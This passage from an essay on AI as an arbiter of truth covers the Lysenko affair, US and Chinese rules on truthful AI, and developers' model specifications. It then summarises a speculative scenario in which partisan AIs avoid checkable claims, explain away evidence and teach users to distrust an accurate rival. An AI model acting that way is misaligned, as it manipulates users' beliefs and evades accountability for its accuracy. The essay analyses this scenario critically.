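If an arbiter really is right 90% of the time, one ruling gives a reader as much information as 27 raw signals do on average. Most people will never collect that much evidence on most questions.

An arbiter can also end disputes that would otherwise go on forever. Two of the earlier readers had 90% and 10% trust in the same advisor, and ended up 90% and 10% confident in its claim however many reports they read. If both accept an independent arbiter as 90% accurate, and it rules that the claim is true, their confidence rises to 99% and 50%. A second such ruling from another independent, equally accurate arbiter raises it to 99.9% and 90%.

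Evans and colleagues add that people who can't tell true AI statements from false ones may reject both and so lose useful knowledge. They also expect that AI systems with a reputation for truthfulness could act as trusted third parties in negotiations and help detect fraud.

These benefits depend on people giving an accurate arbiter a good deal of weight, so telling them to distrust all arbiters would protect against error but lose much of the benefit. It would be better if people weighed an arbiter's judgments according to its record, and if someone other than the arbiter heard appeals.

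### Lysenko's biology

For much of the period from the 1930s to the 1960s, Soviet biology came close to meeting all four conditions. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko became famous in the late 1920s for promoting vernalisation, in which farmers moisten and chill winter wheat seed so they can sow it in spring. He later claimed that such treatments could change a plant's heredity, and he denied that genes exist. Much of his evidence came from questionnaires filled in by collective farms, which often had no proper comparison plots.

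Stalin praised Lysenko publicly in 1935, and in 1938 Lysenko became president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which gave him power over appointments and research. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, Lysenko told a meeting of the academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited. Universities then dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics, and laboratories destroyed their stocks of fruit flies.

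Once the Party approved Lysenko's doctrine, questioning it meant questioning the Party, so its standing became fixed. Lysenko and his allies judged the research that might have refuted them, and their opponents lost their jobs and their access to journals. Harvests provided an independent but weak test of the doctrine, because they varied with the weather and officials could blame failures on farmers for applying the method badly.

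Evidence against Lysenko's claims survived in places he did not control. Geneticists abroad kept working, and American farmers were growing highly productive hybrid maize, which breeders had developed with methods Lysenko's school opposed. Soviet physicists could shelter some genetic research because the nuclear programme required knowledge of how radiation affects heredity. In 1955, about 300 scientists signed a letter to the Central Committee criticising Lysenko.

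Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy in 1956 but regained it in 1961 with the support of Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1964, the Academy of Sciences, a separate body that elected its own members, rejected one of Lysenko's allies after the physicist Andrei Sakharov and others spoke against him. Khrushchev fell from power that October. Lysenko lost his post as head of the Institute of Genetics in 1965, and a commission that inspected his experimental farm found that its records did not support his claims about breeding dairy cattle.

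The doctrine's official monopoly lasted about 16 years, and Lysenko's influence about 30. Decisive evidence for genetics existed throughout, and even the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 did not remove him from power. He lost power when his political protection ended and people outside his control could examine his work. This suggests that the first two conditions mattered most, though one case can't establish that. The comparison is also limited because few arbiters of AI speech would have secret police to enforce their decisions.

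The error was also largely confined to one group of countries, so Soviet biologists could recover quickly by learning from foreign textbooks and colleagues. If the whole world relied on one AI, there might be no such outside source. This would be a more serious form of the problem that arises when a global AI replaces local ones.

### Government rules on truthful AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must be "truth-seeking", which means they answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "ideologically neutral", which means they do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and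 inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order creates no body to rule on individual claims, and it lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their models' instructions and test results, which could help users correct for a slant. But it names only one ideology as an example of bias, and a government that defines neutrality can build its own slant into the definition.

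*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. They must write the principles into new contracts, collect basic documents about each model and let staff report answers that break the rules. For some uses, they may also ask for bias test results or details of changes a developer made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the administration extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions for applying the guidance.

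The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much federal purchasing, made its proposed AI requirement for contractors stricter. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their AI followed the principles. The June draft required them to ensure it, and no longer named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

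*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause is softer. The clause drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and asks only for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. However, the government may test a model for truthfulness, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model's use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

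According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to follow. The Pentagon's version came a day later, in a memo that keeps both of the original principles, states that compliance is mandatory and supplies model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Two large federal buyers therefore now use noticeably different wording for the same policy.

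The US rules come closest to the second condition, because the government both sets the test and decides whether a model has passed. They do much less to bring about the third, because they cover only what the government buys, and the order says that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how AI works in the private market. The rules could still affect everyone if developers found it easier to sell one model to all their customers than to maintain a separate one for the government.

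China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services for the public. They require providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their systems generate. They also require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid anything that incites people to subvert state power. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities.

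In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that set numerical thresholds for these duties. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a list of questions it should answer. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

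Accuracy and political acceptability are compatible on most subjects, such as chemistry or cookery. When they conflict, as they do over the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the rules put acceptability first. The state defines what is acceptable and limits access to sources that disagree, so on these subjects China meets the second and third conditions much more fully than the United States. Many of the resulting answers are refusals, which leave users ignorant rather than wrong. People who can reach foreign sources can still find out what is missing.

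### Developers' own rules

AI companies also write rules for their models. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructed its models to help users reach their own conclusions and never to steer them in pursuit of an agenda. On disputed subjects, it told them to describe the significant views fairly and give more weight to those with better support. OpenAI has since revised the document.

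In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. Its reason is that a system talking to so many people could shift a whole society's opinions in a way no individual could. Anthropic wants Claude to hold back its opinions mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, it wants Claude to say so, even if the answer is unwelcome.

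These documents address the first condition by discouraging models from seeking too much deference. If users follow their own reasoning, a model's wrong answer is less likely to settle the matter. But someone still has to decide which questions are open. Treating a settled question as open gives a falsehood undeserved support, while the opposite mistake makes the model an arbiter. The developer makes that decision, trains the model to follow it and does much of the testing, so the second condition largely remains. Users can switch to a competitor, but that helps only if they can tell which model is more accurate.

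### A separate AI for every camp

Competition could also produce lasting error without any central arbiter. Gooen (2025) imagines this in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a piece labelled speculative fiction. In the scenario, set in 2028, people on the American right mostly consult one AI, people on the far left another, and people in the middle a third. A fourth AI is the most accurate, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and few people care about the tests that show its accuracy.

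At first, the accurate AI wins money by betting against the other AIs. They respond by agreeing with it about precise near-term facts, where they would otherwise lose. On everything else, they develop worldviews that are very hard to test or in which the bets do not count. The AIs then compete for the remaining undecided people, until most people with significant resources are locked in to one of them.

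Each of the less accurate AIs in the story is a small arbiter that meets most or all of the four conditions. Its users trust it regardless of its record, it explains away the evidence against it, and on larger questions it avoids claims that could be checked against outcomes. The right-wing AI also teaches its users to distrust the accurate one. Having several arbiters therefore does not guarantee that errors are corrected. In the story, short-term forecasts can also be excellent while beliefs about larger questions drift apart, so an AI's good forecasting record would be a poor reason to trust it on those questions.

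The evidence on political fact-checking gives mixed support to Gooen's scenario, in which partisan AIs side with their users. People tended to choose chatbots along party lines, but in He and colleagues' experiment they followed the other side's chatbot almost as much as their own side's. Republicans tended to prefer Grok, but Grok did not favour them.

The remedies for a single official arbiter and for a set of partisan AIs are partly opposite. More independent evaluators would protect people against a single arbiter, while people divided among partisan AIs need a common test that every camp accepts. Evaluators could score all AIs on the same claims and publish the results, as long as they included politically awkward questions and questions that take a long time to settle, as well as next month's events. In Gooen's story, such scores already exist and change nothing, because the people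 who most need them have learned to ignore them. A common test would probably have to win people's trust before they became attached to one AI.
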